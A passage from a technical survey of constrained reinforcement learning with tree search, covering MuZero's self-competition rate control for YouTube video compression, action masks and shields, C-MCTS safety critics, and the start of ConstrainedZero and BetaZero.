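Two years after RAlph, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues at DeepMind and Google put a constraint on a learner that has a full neural network and doesn't need to know the probability of every outcome. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022), they trained MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, to compress videos at the highest possible quality without exceeding a size that the user sets. In their final design, each attempt at a video counts as a win or a loss, depending on how it compares with the agent's earlier attempts at the same video. The design has no Lagrange multiplier to tune and no linear programme.

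### A model that predicts only what the search uses

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules that AlphaZero's search relies on with three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ returns the usual policy and value. The search uses real observations only at the root and computes every step below it with $g$.

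To train the three functions, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded run and feeds the next five actions through $g$, one at a time. At each step it compares its predictions with the actual reward, the return that followed and the policy that the search produced at that point. The loss does not require the hidden state to resemble the real state. Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat the previous best learner in 42 of 57 Atari video games.

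Two of these choices can make a constraint harder to enforce. The hidden state only has to support the predictions in the loss, so the model can discard the information needed to predict a cost unless the designer adds the cost to the training targets. Also, $g$ returns a single next state for each action, so the search can't represent an action that fails 1% of the time. Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events to future work. Video compression avoids this second problem because encoding a video twice with the same settings produces the same file.

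### One setting per frame

VP9 is a video format that YouTube uses widely, and libvpx is the open-source program that encodes it. libvpx needs a quantisation parameter (QP), a whole number from 0 to 255, for every frame. A lower QP preserves more detail but uses more bits. The rate controller, which chooses the QPs, has to spread a limited number of bits over the whole video. If a quiet interview cuts to a football match halfway through, a controller that uses too many bits on the interview leaves the match blurred. The encoder also builds some frames from others, called reference frames, so encoding a reference frame well improves the frames built from it.

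Mandhane and colleagues wrote this as a CMDP without discounting. The agent first receives statistics from a quick preliminary pass over the video, and then picks a QP for each frame in turn. The reward comes at the end and is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the result,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{mean squared error}},$$

in decibels (dB). Halving the error adds about 3 dB. The cost, which also comes at the end, is the bitrate, and the threshold is the user's target, between 256 and 768 kilobits per second (kbps).

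A CMDP's limit applies to an average, but a user who asks for 512 kbps wants each file to stay within that limit, so averaging over videos would not help. The agent therefore faces a separate constrained problem for every combination of video and target bitrate.

### Why the Lagrangian failed

The textbook approach would reward PSNR minus λ times the bitrate and adjust λ during training. An agent with this reward raises the bitrate until one more kbps would add less than λ dB. Suppose the target is 512 kbps and λ is 0.005, and that at the target one more kbps would add 0.002 dB to an interview and 0.010 dB to a football clip. The agent then stops short of the target on the interview and overshoots it on the football clip, and changing λ to correct one makes the other worse. Even for a single clip, a different target needs a different λ, because each additional bit improves the picture less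 than the one before.

Mandhane and colleagues tried the Lagrangian with MuZero anyway. They needed several rounds of tuning to get a stable agent, which overshot the target in 25.8% of test cases, nearly always by more than 5%. It came within 5% of the target in only 0.7% of cases. About three quarters of cases fell well below the target. This pattern can be expected when a single multiplier is applied to very different videos.

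The agent also needed 256% more bits than libvpx for the same PSNR, about 3.6 times as many, and a badly chosen λ doesn't easily explain that. A wrong λ makes the agent aim for the wrong file size, but the comparison is at equal quality, so the agent must also have distributed its bits badly among the frames. The trial is therefore better evidence that the training was unstable than that no Lagrangian method could work. For example, a network might predict a separate λ for each video and target, but the paper doesn't report trying this.

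### The return as a contest

The replacement is self-competition. For every pair of video and target, the agent keeps a record of two running averages, the PSNR $P_{\text{EMA}}$ and the overshoot $O_{\text{EMA}}$, where overshoot is bitrate minus target. After a new attempt with results $P$ and $O$, the return is

$$\operatorname{sgn}(P - P_{\text{EMA}})\cdot \mathbb{1}[O_{\text{EMA}} \le 0,\; O \le 0] \;-\; \operatorname{sgn}\big(\max(O,0) - \max(O_{\text{EMA}},0)\big).$$

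Here sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The first term compares quality and counts only if the record and the new attempt are both within the target. The second term compares overshoots, treating everything within the target as zero. With a target of 512 kbps, three cases might look like this:

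| Record | New attempt | Quality term | Overshoot term | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kbps, 38.0 dB | 508 kbps, 38.4 dB | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 500 kbps, 38.0 dB | 520 kbps, 39.0 dB | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 560 kbps, 39.0 dB | 530 kbps, 37.5 dB | 0 | +1 | +1 |

In the second row, the picture is better but the file now exceeds the target size, so the agent loses. In the third, the picture is worse and the file is still too large, but the agent wins because the file is closer to the target than before. The agent therefore learns to meet the target first and improve quality afterwards. As the agent improves, so does the record it has to beat.

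Returns between −1 and 1 also suit AlphaZero's value head, unlike large penalties. In a sense, λ is still present. Mandhane and colleagues show that the same return results from a Lagrangian with λ fixed at 1, if the objective is to beat the record's quality and the constraint is not to exceed its overshoot. The same value of λ works for every video because taking signs removes the units.

But the signs also discard the size of a violation, so exceeding the target by 1 kbps is penalized as much as exceeding it by 100. More importantly, the user can't set how often violations happen. Suppose it is uncertain how many bits the last frames will need. One plan beats the record with probability 0.8 and overshoots with probability 0.2, for an expected return of 0.6. Another never overshoots and beats the record with probability 0.7, for an expected return of 0.4. The agent therefore chooses the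 first plan, even though it exceeds the target in a fifth of cases.

Implementations should follow the equation rather than the pseudocode in the appendix, which adds the new attempt to the record, with a weight of 0.9, before comparing the two. With a target of 512 kbps, a record of 560 kbps and 39.0 dB, and a new attempt at 500 kbps and 37.5 dB, the equation gives +1 because only the new attempt is within the target. The pseudocode first changes the record's overshoot from 48 to 0.1 × 48 − 0.9 × 12 = −6 kbps, and its PSNR to 37.65 dB. Both then count as within the target, so the agent gets −1 for the new attempt's lower PSNR, even though it corrected the overshoot.

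### Training and results

The training set had 20,000 videos, each three to seven seconds long. Each video had five possible targets, so there were 100,000 records, one for each pair of video and target. The search used 200 simulations per frame. Besides the policy and value, the network learned to predict the PSNR and bits of the last frame and the final PSNR and bitrate of the whole video. Mandhane and colleagues found these additional predictions crucial, as one would expect, since nothing else trains the hidden state to track bits.

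The researchers tested the agent, MuZero-RC, on 3,062 five-second clips that it had not trained on, using nine target bitrates for each clip. They also tested a variant, Augmented MuZero-RC, which uses PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot instead of PSNR when comparing an attempt with the agent's own record. Overshoot is negative below the target, so saving 100 kbps there counts as much as gaining 0.5 dB. The 0.005 factor is roughly the average slope of VP9's quality curve. The variant, which performed better, therefore brings back a fixed penalty on bitrate, but only for attempts that already meet the target.

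| | libvpx | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitrate at equal PSNR | baseline | −4.72% | −6.28% |
| Bitrate at equal VMAF | baseline | −0.53% | −1.88% |
| Above target | 64.0% | 20.3% | 16.1% |
| More than 5% above target | 6.1% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Within 5% of target | 71.3% | 84.1% | 70.1% |

The headline saving of 6.28% comes from the augmented variant. It shrinks to 1.88% under VMAF, a measure of how good a video looks to people, which suggests that much of the gain is specific to the measure the agent trained on. MuZero-RC exceeds the target size a third as often as libvpx, and the same ratio holds for large violations. But libvpx is a weak baseline for this comparison because it exceeds the target in most cases, usually by a little. Mandhane and colleagues say that small violations are acceptable in practice, but a violation rate of 16% to 20% would be too high for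 a limit that had to hold.

Some individual encodings show planning. In one clip with a scene change near the end, libvpx ran out of bits and encoded the last frames badly, while MuZero-RC had saved some bits from the first 140 frames. Tree search had improved the agent's policy during training, but searching on every frame would take too long in practice, so the tests used the policy head's most probable QP, which also made the agent deterministic.

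### On YouTube

DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports that the controller was running on a portion of YouTube's live traffic and had reduced bitrate by 4% on average. Kahn's *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (2022) gives a higher share, citing Zhernov's statement that the system was in use on most, though not all, of YouTube's videos. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) repeats the 4% and adds that MuZero had begun to help decide how the encoder groups frames and which it uses as references. The company's undated page *AlphaZero and MuZero* still describes the YouTube work in the present tense.

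All of these figures come from the company, and none of the accounts includes how often live encodings exceed their targets. Still, any use outside the laboratory is unusual for a constrained learner of this kind.

Live use also exposed a flaw in the measure of quality that meeting the bitrate target couldn't correct. On slideshows, the agent often used too many bits on the transitions, which have the most movement, and too few on the slides that people look at. Chenjie Gu, one of the researchers, told Kahn that YouTube's engineers fixed this with hard-coded rules for such videos.

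### From a score to beat to an opponent to beat

The idea of competing against one's own results came from work on bin packing. In *Ranked Reward*, Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) wanted to give single-agent tasks the benefit of an opponent that is always about equally strong. Their agent packs items into the smallest possible bin and keeps its last 250 scores. A new solution gets a reward of +1 if it beats a chosen percentile of those scores, such as the 75th, and −1 if it falls short. Ties get +1 or −1 at random, because an agent that could win by matching the threshold would have no reason to improve.

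Ranking can turn a small difference in score into the difference between a win and a loss, which is easier for a value network to learn. In one set of problems, the best possible score was 1.00 and the next best was 0.96, which the network could easily confuse. With 10 items, the agent learned faster with ranking than without it at all three percentiles tested. On larger problems, the agent with ranking also did better than Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that could sometimes barely find a valid packing in five minutes.

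Using one threshold for all problems is a weakness, because a perfect solution to a hard problem can score below an average solution to an easy one, and the agent then gets −1 for it. This matters little for bin-packing problems of one size, which are similar enough, but videos differ more, so MuZero-RC keeps a record for each video and target.

Each pair of video and target needs several attempts before its record is meaningful, so the work grows with the number of videos times the number of targets. Mandhane and colleagues generated 400 million frames, or 4,000 per pair, which is about 27 attempts at a 150-frame clip. They suggest that a network could predict the record for videos it has not seen.

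*Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues, 2023) introduced another form of self-competition, GAZ Play-to-Plan. It builds on Gumbel AlphaZero, a 2022 variant whose search still improves the policy when it has few simulations. Two players receive identical copies of a problem, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, and take turns extending their own solutions. The learner uses tree search, while its opponent, the best earlier version of the learner, simply plays its most probable action. The value network takes both partial solutions as input and estimates which player will win. Because the opponent solves each new problem alongside the learner, no stored record is needed for that problem. The learner can also compare its progress with the opponent's at every step, whereas a score would give only the final result.

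Subtracting the opponent's result from the learner's doesn't change which of the learner's actions is best on average, and Pirnay and colleagues prove that improvements against the opponent carry over to the original task. But the proof applies to the difference in results, and the network learns only the sign of that difference. An agent that maximises its chance of winning may therefore prefer many narrow wins to fewer large ones.

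The method was compared with three single-player versions of Gumbel AlphaZero, which were given twice as many simulations. The figures show how far the solutions were from the optimal tour of 100 cities and from the best known schedule for 30 jobs on 20 machines.

| Method | Tour | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| No competition | 27.2% | 34.4% |
| No competition, values from 20 steps ahead | 17.7% | 114.6% |
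| Competition against a score | 44.4% | 222.1% |
| Play-to-Plan, opponent plays greedily in the search | 3.2% | 30.6% |

Competing against a score gave the worst results in both columns, even though the score came from a fresh attempt at the same problem and so accounted for the problem's difficulty. On smaller problems, competing against a score was competitive with the other methods, and with 15 jobs and 15 machines it beat both versions without competition. These results come from one training run per method, but they suggest that MuZero-RC's success with a stored score may not extend to much harder tasks.

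Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TSS GAZ PTP*, argue that the opponent can also become too easy to beat on complicated problems, because only the learner searches. They therefore have the opponent play greedily for the first 20,000 of 50,000 training episodes and search after that. Their main test was routing electric delivery vehicles, each with a load limit of 4,000 kg, an 80 kWh battery and a maximum working time for the driver. The planner has to serve every customer once and fit in charging stops.

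With 50 customers, the two-stage method's routes used 463.9 kWh on average, far less than the 550.8 kWh for a tuned version of Play-to-Plan. An existing learner without self-competition came close, at 464.7 kWh, when it sampled 12,800 solutions and kept the best. Gurobi's routes were better than the two-stage method's by about 2% with 10 customers and 4% with 20, but there is no Gurobi result for 50.

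"Multi-constrained" in Wang and colleagues' title describes the routing problem. The contest compares only energy or distance, so it plays no part in enforcing the limits. The remaining battery, load and time are part of the state, and the policy chooses among legal actions. Of these methods, only MuZero-RC uses the contest itself to train the agent to respect a limit.

### Runs that can be repeated and checked

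Self-competition needs at least two attempts at the same problem. This is possible with a video file, a map, or a simulator that can restart from a saved state. A robot in a busy street never meets the same traffic twice, so one attempt may beat another only because the traffic was easier.

Competing against one's own record also requires a limit that can be checked in a single run. One encoding shows whether a video fits within its limit, but one run can't show whether an agent fails in more than 1% of runs. In the two-action example, where the safe action earns 2 and the risky one fails 4% of the time, suppose that failure counts as an overshoot and that the record comes from the safe action. If every surviving risky run earns more than 2, the risky action wins (+1) with probability 0.96 and loses (-1) with probability 0.04, for an expected return of 0.92. Repeating the safe action ties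 and gets 0. The agent therefore chooses the risky action and fails in 4% of runs, because the return doesn't depend on the 1% threshold.

A designer could instead treat a large batch of runs as one attempt and compare failure rates. In 1,000 runs, a policy that fails 1% of the time has about 10 failures, give or take 3, and one that fails 2% of the time has about 20, give or take 4. Each win or loss would then require roughly a thousand runs.

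### Two players and a cost limit

The opponent in Play-to-Plan can't interfere with the learner, because each works on a separate copy of the problem. In a real two-player game, one side's moves can raise the other side's costs. Nobody appears to have published an AlphaZero-style learner for such a game in which a player also has a cost limit. The theory of constrained Markov games, which extend CMDPs to several players, suggests why such a learner would need more than an additional network head.

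Self-play normally aims for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) gives the constrained version, in which every player meets their limits and none can gain by switching to another policy that still meets them. With these limits, the policies a player may use depend on what the others do, which can leave a game with no equilibrium.

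Suppose a courier chooses between a shortcut and a road, while an opponent chooses whether to guard the shortcut. The numbers are the courier's payoffs, which the opponent wants to keep low.

| | Opponent guards | Opponent stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 0, and the courier is caught | 1 |
| Road | 0.5 | 0 |

Without a limit, this game has an equilibrium in which both sides randomise. If the courier must never be caught, no pair of policies is stable. When the opponent guards with any positive probability, the courier must always take the road, and guarding then only helps the courier, so the opponent would rather stay away. When the opponent always stays away, the courier always takes the short cut, so the opponent would rather guard.

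*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) notes this possibility and studies limits that all players share. A shared limit would fix the example by barring the opponent from guarding a short cut that the courier uses, but few adversaries would accept such a rule. There are also few general results for undiscounted totals, which a failure probability requires.

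Allowing the courier to be caught in 1% of runs restores an equilibrium. The courier takes the short cut a third of the time and the opponent guards 3% of the time, which gives exactly 1% and a payoff of 1/3. But the opponent would do equally well by always guarding, and the courier would then be caught in a third of runs, so whether the courier stays within the limit depends on how the opponent plays. Self-play would have the same problem, because a failure rate measured against the current copy of the agent is a poor predictor of the rate against other opponents. To stay within 1% against every opponent, the courier can take the short cut in only 1% of runs, which lowers the payoff it can guarantee from 1/3 to 0.01.

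*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) comes closest to training for that stricter guarantee. It treats disturbances as an adversary that can attack either safety or performance. It first looks for the largest set of states in which the controller can stay safe whatever the adversary does. Its safety limit applies to every state and its dynamics are deterministic, so it doesn't allocate a small permitted probability of failure.

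Lagrange multipliers are also less dependable with several players. With a single agent, the dual has the same optimum as the constrained problem because the agent can mix its policies. Players who randomise independently, however, can't reproduce every average of their joint policies. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) examines games in which one shared function tracks what each player gains by changing policy, so the players' interests largely agree. Even in these games the two optima can differ, and when they are equal, solving the dual may still return policies that violate the constraints.

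## Ruling actions out: masks, shields and learned safety critics

Lagrange multipliers and self-competition both work through the reward, so they discourage actions that break the limit but leave them available. A designer can instead remove those actions from the search, as AlphaZero does with illegal moves. This is reliable when a program can check exactly whether an action is acceptable. It gets harder when that depends on what happens later, and harder still when a neural network has to estimate it.

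### Masks

Kremer, Javadi-Abhari and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *Optimizing the non-Clifford-count in unitary synthesis using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single-player AlphaZero to design quantum circuits. The agent starts from the operation the circuit should perform and removes one non-Clifford gate at a time until only Clifford gates, which are easier to implement, are left. The shortest solution therefore uses the fewest non-Clifford gates. With four qubits, the agent chooses from 512 actions at each step.

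Before each decision, a separate procedure computes a mask that is 1 for allowed actions and 0 for the rest. The program adds a large negative number to the policy head's raw score for every disallowed action, which makes the action's probability zero, and the search never adds these actions to the tree. The training loss applies the same mask, so the network doesn't have to learn to avoid them. Kremer and colleagues dropped the tree search in their benchmarks because sampling from the policy head was much faster, and the mask still excluded the same actions.

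A mask guarantees that the agent never takes a masked action, but it is only as accurate as the test that decides which actions to mask. In chess the test is exact, while in the circuit work it is a heuristic for shortening the search. The heuristic splits the possible next steps into two groups by whether they raise a measure of complexity, and keeps the smaller group. If it is wrong about a circuit, the mask removes the best solution and training cannot recover it. For a safety limit, failing to mask a dangerous action is the more serious error.

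Looking only one step ahead can also lead the agent into a dead end. Suppose a car moves 4 cells per step and can slow down by 1 each step. To avoid hitting a wall, it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 free cells. With 5 free cells, it can avoid a collision on the next step, so a one-step mask detects no violation, even though a crash is already unavoidable.

### Shields

A shield is a mask that rules out actions based on their future consequences. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) distinguishes pre-shields, which give the agent a set of allowed actions before it chooses, from post-shields, which replace a bad action after the agent has chosen it. A pre-shield fits tree search better because the planner can apply it at every node.

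To build a classical shield, the designer treats the environment as an opponent that may pick any possible outcome. The calculation starts with all states that are not failures. It removes every state in which every action could lead to a failure or to a state already removed, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. In the car example, this removes the state with speed 4 and 5 free cells. The remaining states are called the winning region, and the shield allows only actions whose possible outcomes all lie in it.

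An agent that starts in this region never fails, however badly it has learned its task, provided that the model includes every outcome that can occur. The calculation doesn't need the outcomes' probabilities, but it must cover the whole state space. It also allows no risk, so if every action has some tiny chance of failure, the winning region is empty.

A shield that allows a small risk has to use probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that automatically translates a grid world into a model for PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic systems. The software computes the risk of every state-action pair and turns the results into a mask. In one test, agents had to avoid slipping into lava. With a risk threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, a shielded agent kept its distance from the lava, earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents.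 An agent without a shield also learned the task reasonably well, but it had accidents throughout training.

Risk can accumulate over a run even when each action stays below a threshold. An agent that takes 50 actions with a 1% risk each fails in nearly 40% of runs. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) solves this by adding a safety level to the state. The agent divides this level among the possible next states, as it does with the remaining threshold in McMahan's algorithm. Any memoryless policy in this enlarged problem then satisfies the risk limit of the original problem. The method needs a model of the MDP and an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from each state.

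### Symbolic advice inside the search

Computing a shield in advance is impractical when a problem has too many states to list. *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin, 2020) instead checks the rules during the search, over only the next $H$ steps. The user writes a rule in formal logic, such as "never touch a ghost" in Pac-Man, and general-purpose logic solvers enforce it.

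Inside the tree, the method uses a solver for quantified Boolean formulas to check whether Pac-Man has a move that leaves it another safe move however the ghosts respond, and so on. For the simulations that continue below the tree, a simpler solver randomly samples paths on which Pac-Man avoids the ghosts. These paths may be safe only because the ghosts play badly, so they can make a position look better than it is.

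Busatto-Gaston and colleagues give conditions under which MCTS with advice keeps its usual convergence guarantee. On two Pac-Man grids, with about $10^{16}$ and $10^{23}$ states, plain MCTS played much worse than people, while MCTS with advice played as well as people or better. Several ghosts can sometimes trap Pac-Man whatever it does, so the solver enforces the rule only when possible. The method needs a formal description of the game's moves, and avoiding danger for $H$ steps doesn't guarantee that a safe move exists afterwards.

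### C-MCTS: learning which branches to prune

Without a formal model, the designer has to learn which actions are dangerous. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) did this for video games with a learned model of the game and safety critics, and acknowledges that the approach gives up the strict guarantees of earlier shields. *C-MCTS*, which Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues first posted the same year, uses safety critics to prune a search tree.

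The method assumes two simulators. One is accurate but too slow for planning in real time, so the designers use it only for training. The other is fast but rough, and the agent plans with it after deployment. The critic gives the fast search information about costs from the accurate simulator.

Training starts with ordinary tree searches in the accurate simulator, which maximise reward minus λ times cost. Between rounds, C-MCTS adjusts λ by dual ascent until the agent's expected cost is at or just below Δ. CC-POMCP adjusts λ during every search, whereas C-MCTS tunes it once, before deployment, and then discards it. C-MCTS keeps the data from every round. The agent tends to break the limit when λ is low and to be overcautious when λ is high, so the data include states where the choice of action decides whether the expected cost ends up above or below Δ. The critic has to be accurate in these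 states, while its errors matter less where every action would keep the expected cost within Δ, or none would.

Several neural networks, called an ensemble, learn from these runs by temporal differences. After the agent takes action $a$ in $s$, reaches $s'$ and chooses $a'$, each network moves its estimate $\hat{Q}_C(s,a)$ towards

$$c(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat{Q}_C(s',a').$$

This target varies less than the total cost of a whole run, because a prediction replaces everything after the next step. But any error in that prediction spreads to the earlier state. The data also conflict, because the future cost of an action depends on what the agent does next, and agents trained with different values of λ act differently. Parthasarathy and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and report that the ensemble and repeated rounds of training made the correct costs predominate.

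After deployment, the search is plain UCT with one change. When it reaches a leaf at depth $t$, it asks the ensemble for the mean prediction $\hat{Q}_C$ and the standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}$ for every action. It prunes an action if

$$\hat{\sigma} \le \sigma_{\max} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^t \hat{Q}_C(s_t,a) > \Delta.$$

Suppose the cost limit is 1, the discount factor is 0.95 and a rover incurs a cost of 1 each time it inspects a rock. A path to a leaf at depth 2 with one inspection, at the second step, has a cost of 0.95 so far. Another inspection would add at least 0.90, so the search prunes it. Driving on has a predicted future cost of 0.05, which brings the total to just under 1 after discounting, so the search keeps it. But the simulations below a leaf don't use the critic, so their rewards can come from behaviour that the search would later prune.

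### Disagreement keeps an action in the tree

The pruning rule treats unfamiliar actions as allowed. If the networks disagree about an action by more than $\sigma_{\max}$, the search ignores their prediction and keeps the action in the tree.

This showed up in a test on Rocksample, the rover problem, over 100 runs. With $\sigma_{\max} = 0.1$, the search ignored most predictions and the agent exceeded its cost limit. With $\sigma_{\max} = 0.5$, the search used most of them, and the agent stayed within its cost limit and had far fewer violations. Lowering the disagreement limit as a precaution would therefore have made the agent less safe.

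Keeping actions whose safety is uncertain makes sense during training, because the agent can try them in the simulator, where a violation is harmless, and the critic learns from the result. After deployment, a violation has real consequences.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach to disagreement in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield compares the remaining cost budget with the highest prediction in the ensemble. Suppose 0.5 of the budget is left and five networks predict future costs of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.8. The mean is 0.6, which is over the budget, but the standard deviation is also about 0.6. C-MCTS with $\sigma_{\max} = 0.5$ would ignore the prediction because the standard deviation is above that threshold, and would keep the action. Kwon and colleagues' shield would use 1.8, which is 1.3 over budget, and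 multiply the action's weight by $e^{-1.3}$, or about 0.27. They also tested a version that removes such actions, with similar results in most tasks.

The shield was applied to an agent that adapts to new tasks from its recent experience without changing its network's weights. In a navigation task, the shield reduced the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87 and raised the average return from 0.62 to 0.90. On a simulated running robot, it cut costs by 81% but reduced the return by 39%. The model behind the shield made its largest prediction errors on this robot, which may explain why the shield was too cautious. The shield doesn't guarantee safety, and the agent still exceeded cost budgets that were close to zero.

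### A limit on each path

C-MCTS also enforces a different limit from the one in a CMDP. It adds the cost so far on each path to the predicted cost of the rest, and compares the total with the whole of Δ. Like Vulcan, it therefore can't offset a higher cost in one branch with a lower cost in another.

But C-MCTS doesn't limit the cost of every run, because its critic predicts the average cost over future chance events. An action that costs 9 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise has an expected cost of 0.9, so a limit of 1 allows it. In the two-action example, C-MCTS with an accurate critic prunes the risky action and earns 2 instead of 4.

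The printed algorithm counts costs only from the root of the current search. If the agent searches again after each real action, the implementer has to update the cost limit $\Delta$ each time. After a first action with cost $c$, the new limit is $(\Delta - c)/\gamma$. Without this update, a rover that had reached its limit could incur the same total cost again.

### Results on Rocksample and Safe Gridworld

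The main comparison was with CC-MCP, the version of CC-POMCP for visible states, on Rocksample grids of increasing size. Each inspection again had a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 1.

| Grid and rocks | CC-MCP simulations | CC-MCP reward | C-MCTS simulations | C-MCTS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 7 rocks | 1,048,576 | 13.72 | 1,024 | 13.93 |
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 1,048,576 | 9.83 | 1,024 | 11.0 |
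| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 1,048,576 | 5.26 | 1,024 | 7.14 |
| 15 × 15, 15 rocks | – | not reached | 256 | 14.29 |

C-MCTS earned more reward than CC-MCP with about a thousandth of the simulations per decision. Its average cost was closer to the limit than CC-MCP's, but fewer of its runs exceeded the limit. CC-MCP's costs varied greatly with the starting position.

The simulation counts exclude C-MCTS's training, which also uses tree searches, and each C-MCTS simulation also has to run the critic. Parthasarathy and colleagues don't compare running times because their code is in Python and CC-MCP's is in C++. They also tested plain MCTS with the correct λ supplied in advance. It too earned more than CC-MCP, and about as much as C-MCTS in most cases, but it broke the limit much more often. This suggests that most of the extra reward comes from not having to find λ during each search, and that the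 critic mainly reduces violations.

When the training searches were shallower, the critic learned the costs of a worse policy, and the deployed agent broke the limit more often.

The Safe Gridworld experiment tested planning with an inaccurate simulator. The agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid to the top right corner and must never enter an unsafe square. In the top row, wind pushes it down one square with probability 0.3. The planning simulator had no wind, while the simulator used to train the critic had wind with probability 0.25. CC-MCP, with 1,048,576 simulations, sometimes took the route along the top and was blown into unsafe squares. C-MCTS, with 512 simulations, always went up the two right-hand columns and had no violations in 100 runs.

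Zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The comparison also favours C-MCTS, since only its critic had information about the wind. The result supports learning costs from the best simulator available, but it can't show that a learned critic would beat CC-MCP's estimates if both used the same simulator.

Errors in the accurate simulator are harder to deal with. In another Rocksample test, the training simulator overstated how well the rover's sensor works at a distance, by up to 11.7 percentage points in one case and up to 32.5 in the other. The agent violated the limit more often with the larger error, because its critic had learned to rely too heavily on the sensor.

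### Why selected cost estimates are too low

A safety critic that is right on average can still underestimate the risk of the actions a planner chooses with it. Suppose ten actions each fail 2% of the time and the limit is 1%, so the planner should prune all ten. For each action, the critic independently predicts either 1% or 3% with equal probability, so its average prediction is correct. The planner prunes all ten only if every prediction is 3%, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, at least one action stays in the tree with a predicted risk of 1%, and the agent takes it and fails twice as often as allowed.

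In general, if $\varepsilon_a$ is an error with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \big(Q_C(s,a) + \varepsilon_a\big)\Big] \le \min_a Q_C(s,a).$$

Each of the actions above has a true risk of 2%, but the lower of two predictions averages 1.5%, and the lowest of all ten averages almost exactly 1%. A tree search makes many such choices because it tests every action at every leaf and then looks for the highest reward among those that pass. It therefore often selects a dangerous action whose risk the critic has underestimated, while overestimates only cause it to discard actions. If the critic then trains on the selected actions, temporal-difference updates spread the low estimates to earlier states.

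Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured this bias in two widely used constrained learners without tree search. CPO limits how far each update may change the policy, and PID Lagrangian adjusts λ with a method from control engineering. They compared the critics' estimates with the average cost of 1,000 runs of the current policy. Both critics consistently and significantly underestimated costs during training in several tasks.

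When Gao and colleagues raised every cost estimate by the same amount, rewards fell, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. Their other method worked better. It keeps a memory of unsafe states and raises the estimated cost of similar states, which brought the average error close to zero and reduced violations.

Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that C-MCTS corrects underestimates automatically. If the critic underestimates an action's cost, the agent tries the action in the accurate simulator, observes the true cost and trains the critic on it. If the critic overestimates the cost, the search prunes the action, which is safe but may lose reward. Repeated training should therefore leave mostly overestimates. This proof sketch assumes that retraining fixes every underestimate the agent has encountered. However, a neural network can correct its estimate for one state and get another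 wrong, and a rare failure may never appear in the training runs. The critic also stops training once the agent is deployed, so it cannot correct errors that appear later.

Overestimating the cost of every action avoids the problem, because even the lowest estimate is then too high. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such overestimates in SOOPER, a learner for continuous control. Like C-MCTS, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a predicted cost and compares the total with the limit. But its prediction assumes that the agent takes the proposed action once and then follows a cautious fallback policy, and it adds a penalty wherever the learned model of the environment is uncertain. If the total reaches the limit, the agent takes the fallback policy's action instead. For example, with a limit of 1, a cost so far of 0.6, a predicted cost of 0.3 and an uncertainty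 penalty of 0.2, the total is 1.1, so the agent uses the fallback action.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent satisfies its expected-cost limit in every training episode. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics with known bounds, and a model with reliable uncertainty estimates. It also requires a safe fallback policy before training starts. For a warehouse robot, that policy may be to stop and wait, but an aircraft in flight needs a more elaborate one.

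## ConstrainedZero, 2024: a network that predicts failure

RAlph kept its risk estimates in a table with one row per state. A table doesn't work when the agent can't see the state and has to act on a belief, because there are infinitely many beliefs and a run rarely visits the same one twice. *ConstrainedZero* replaces the table with a neural network that takes a summary of the belief and predicts the probability that the run will fail. The tree search uses this prediction to rule out actions. The method extends BetaZero, an earlier, unconstrained learner from the same Stanford group.

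### BetaZero searches over beliefs

*BetaZero* (Moss, Corso and colleagues, 2023) keeps AlphaZero's training loop but makes each node of the tree a belief, a probability distribution over hidden states, instead of a position. To simulate an action, the planner draws a hidden state from the belief, moves it forward with a model of the task, draws an observation and computes the next belief. A belief is usually represented by a set of particles, sampled states that together approximate the distribution.

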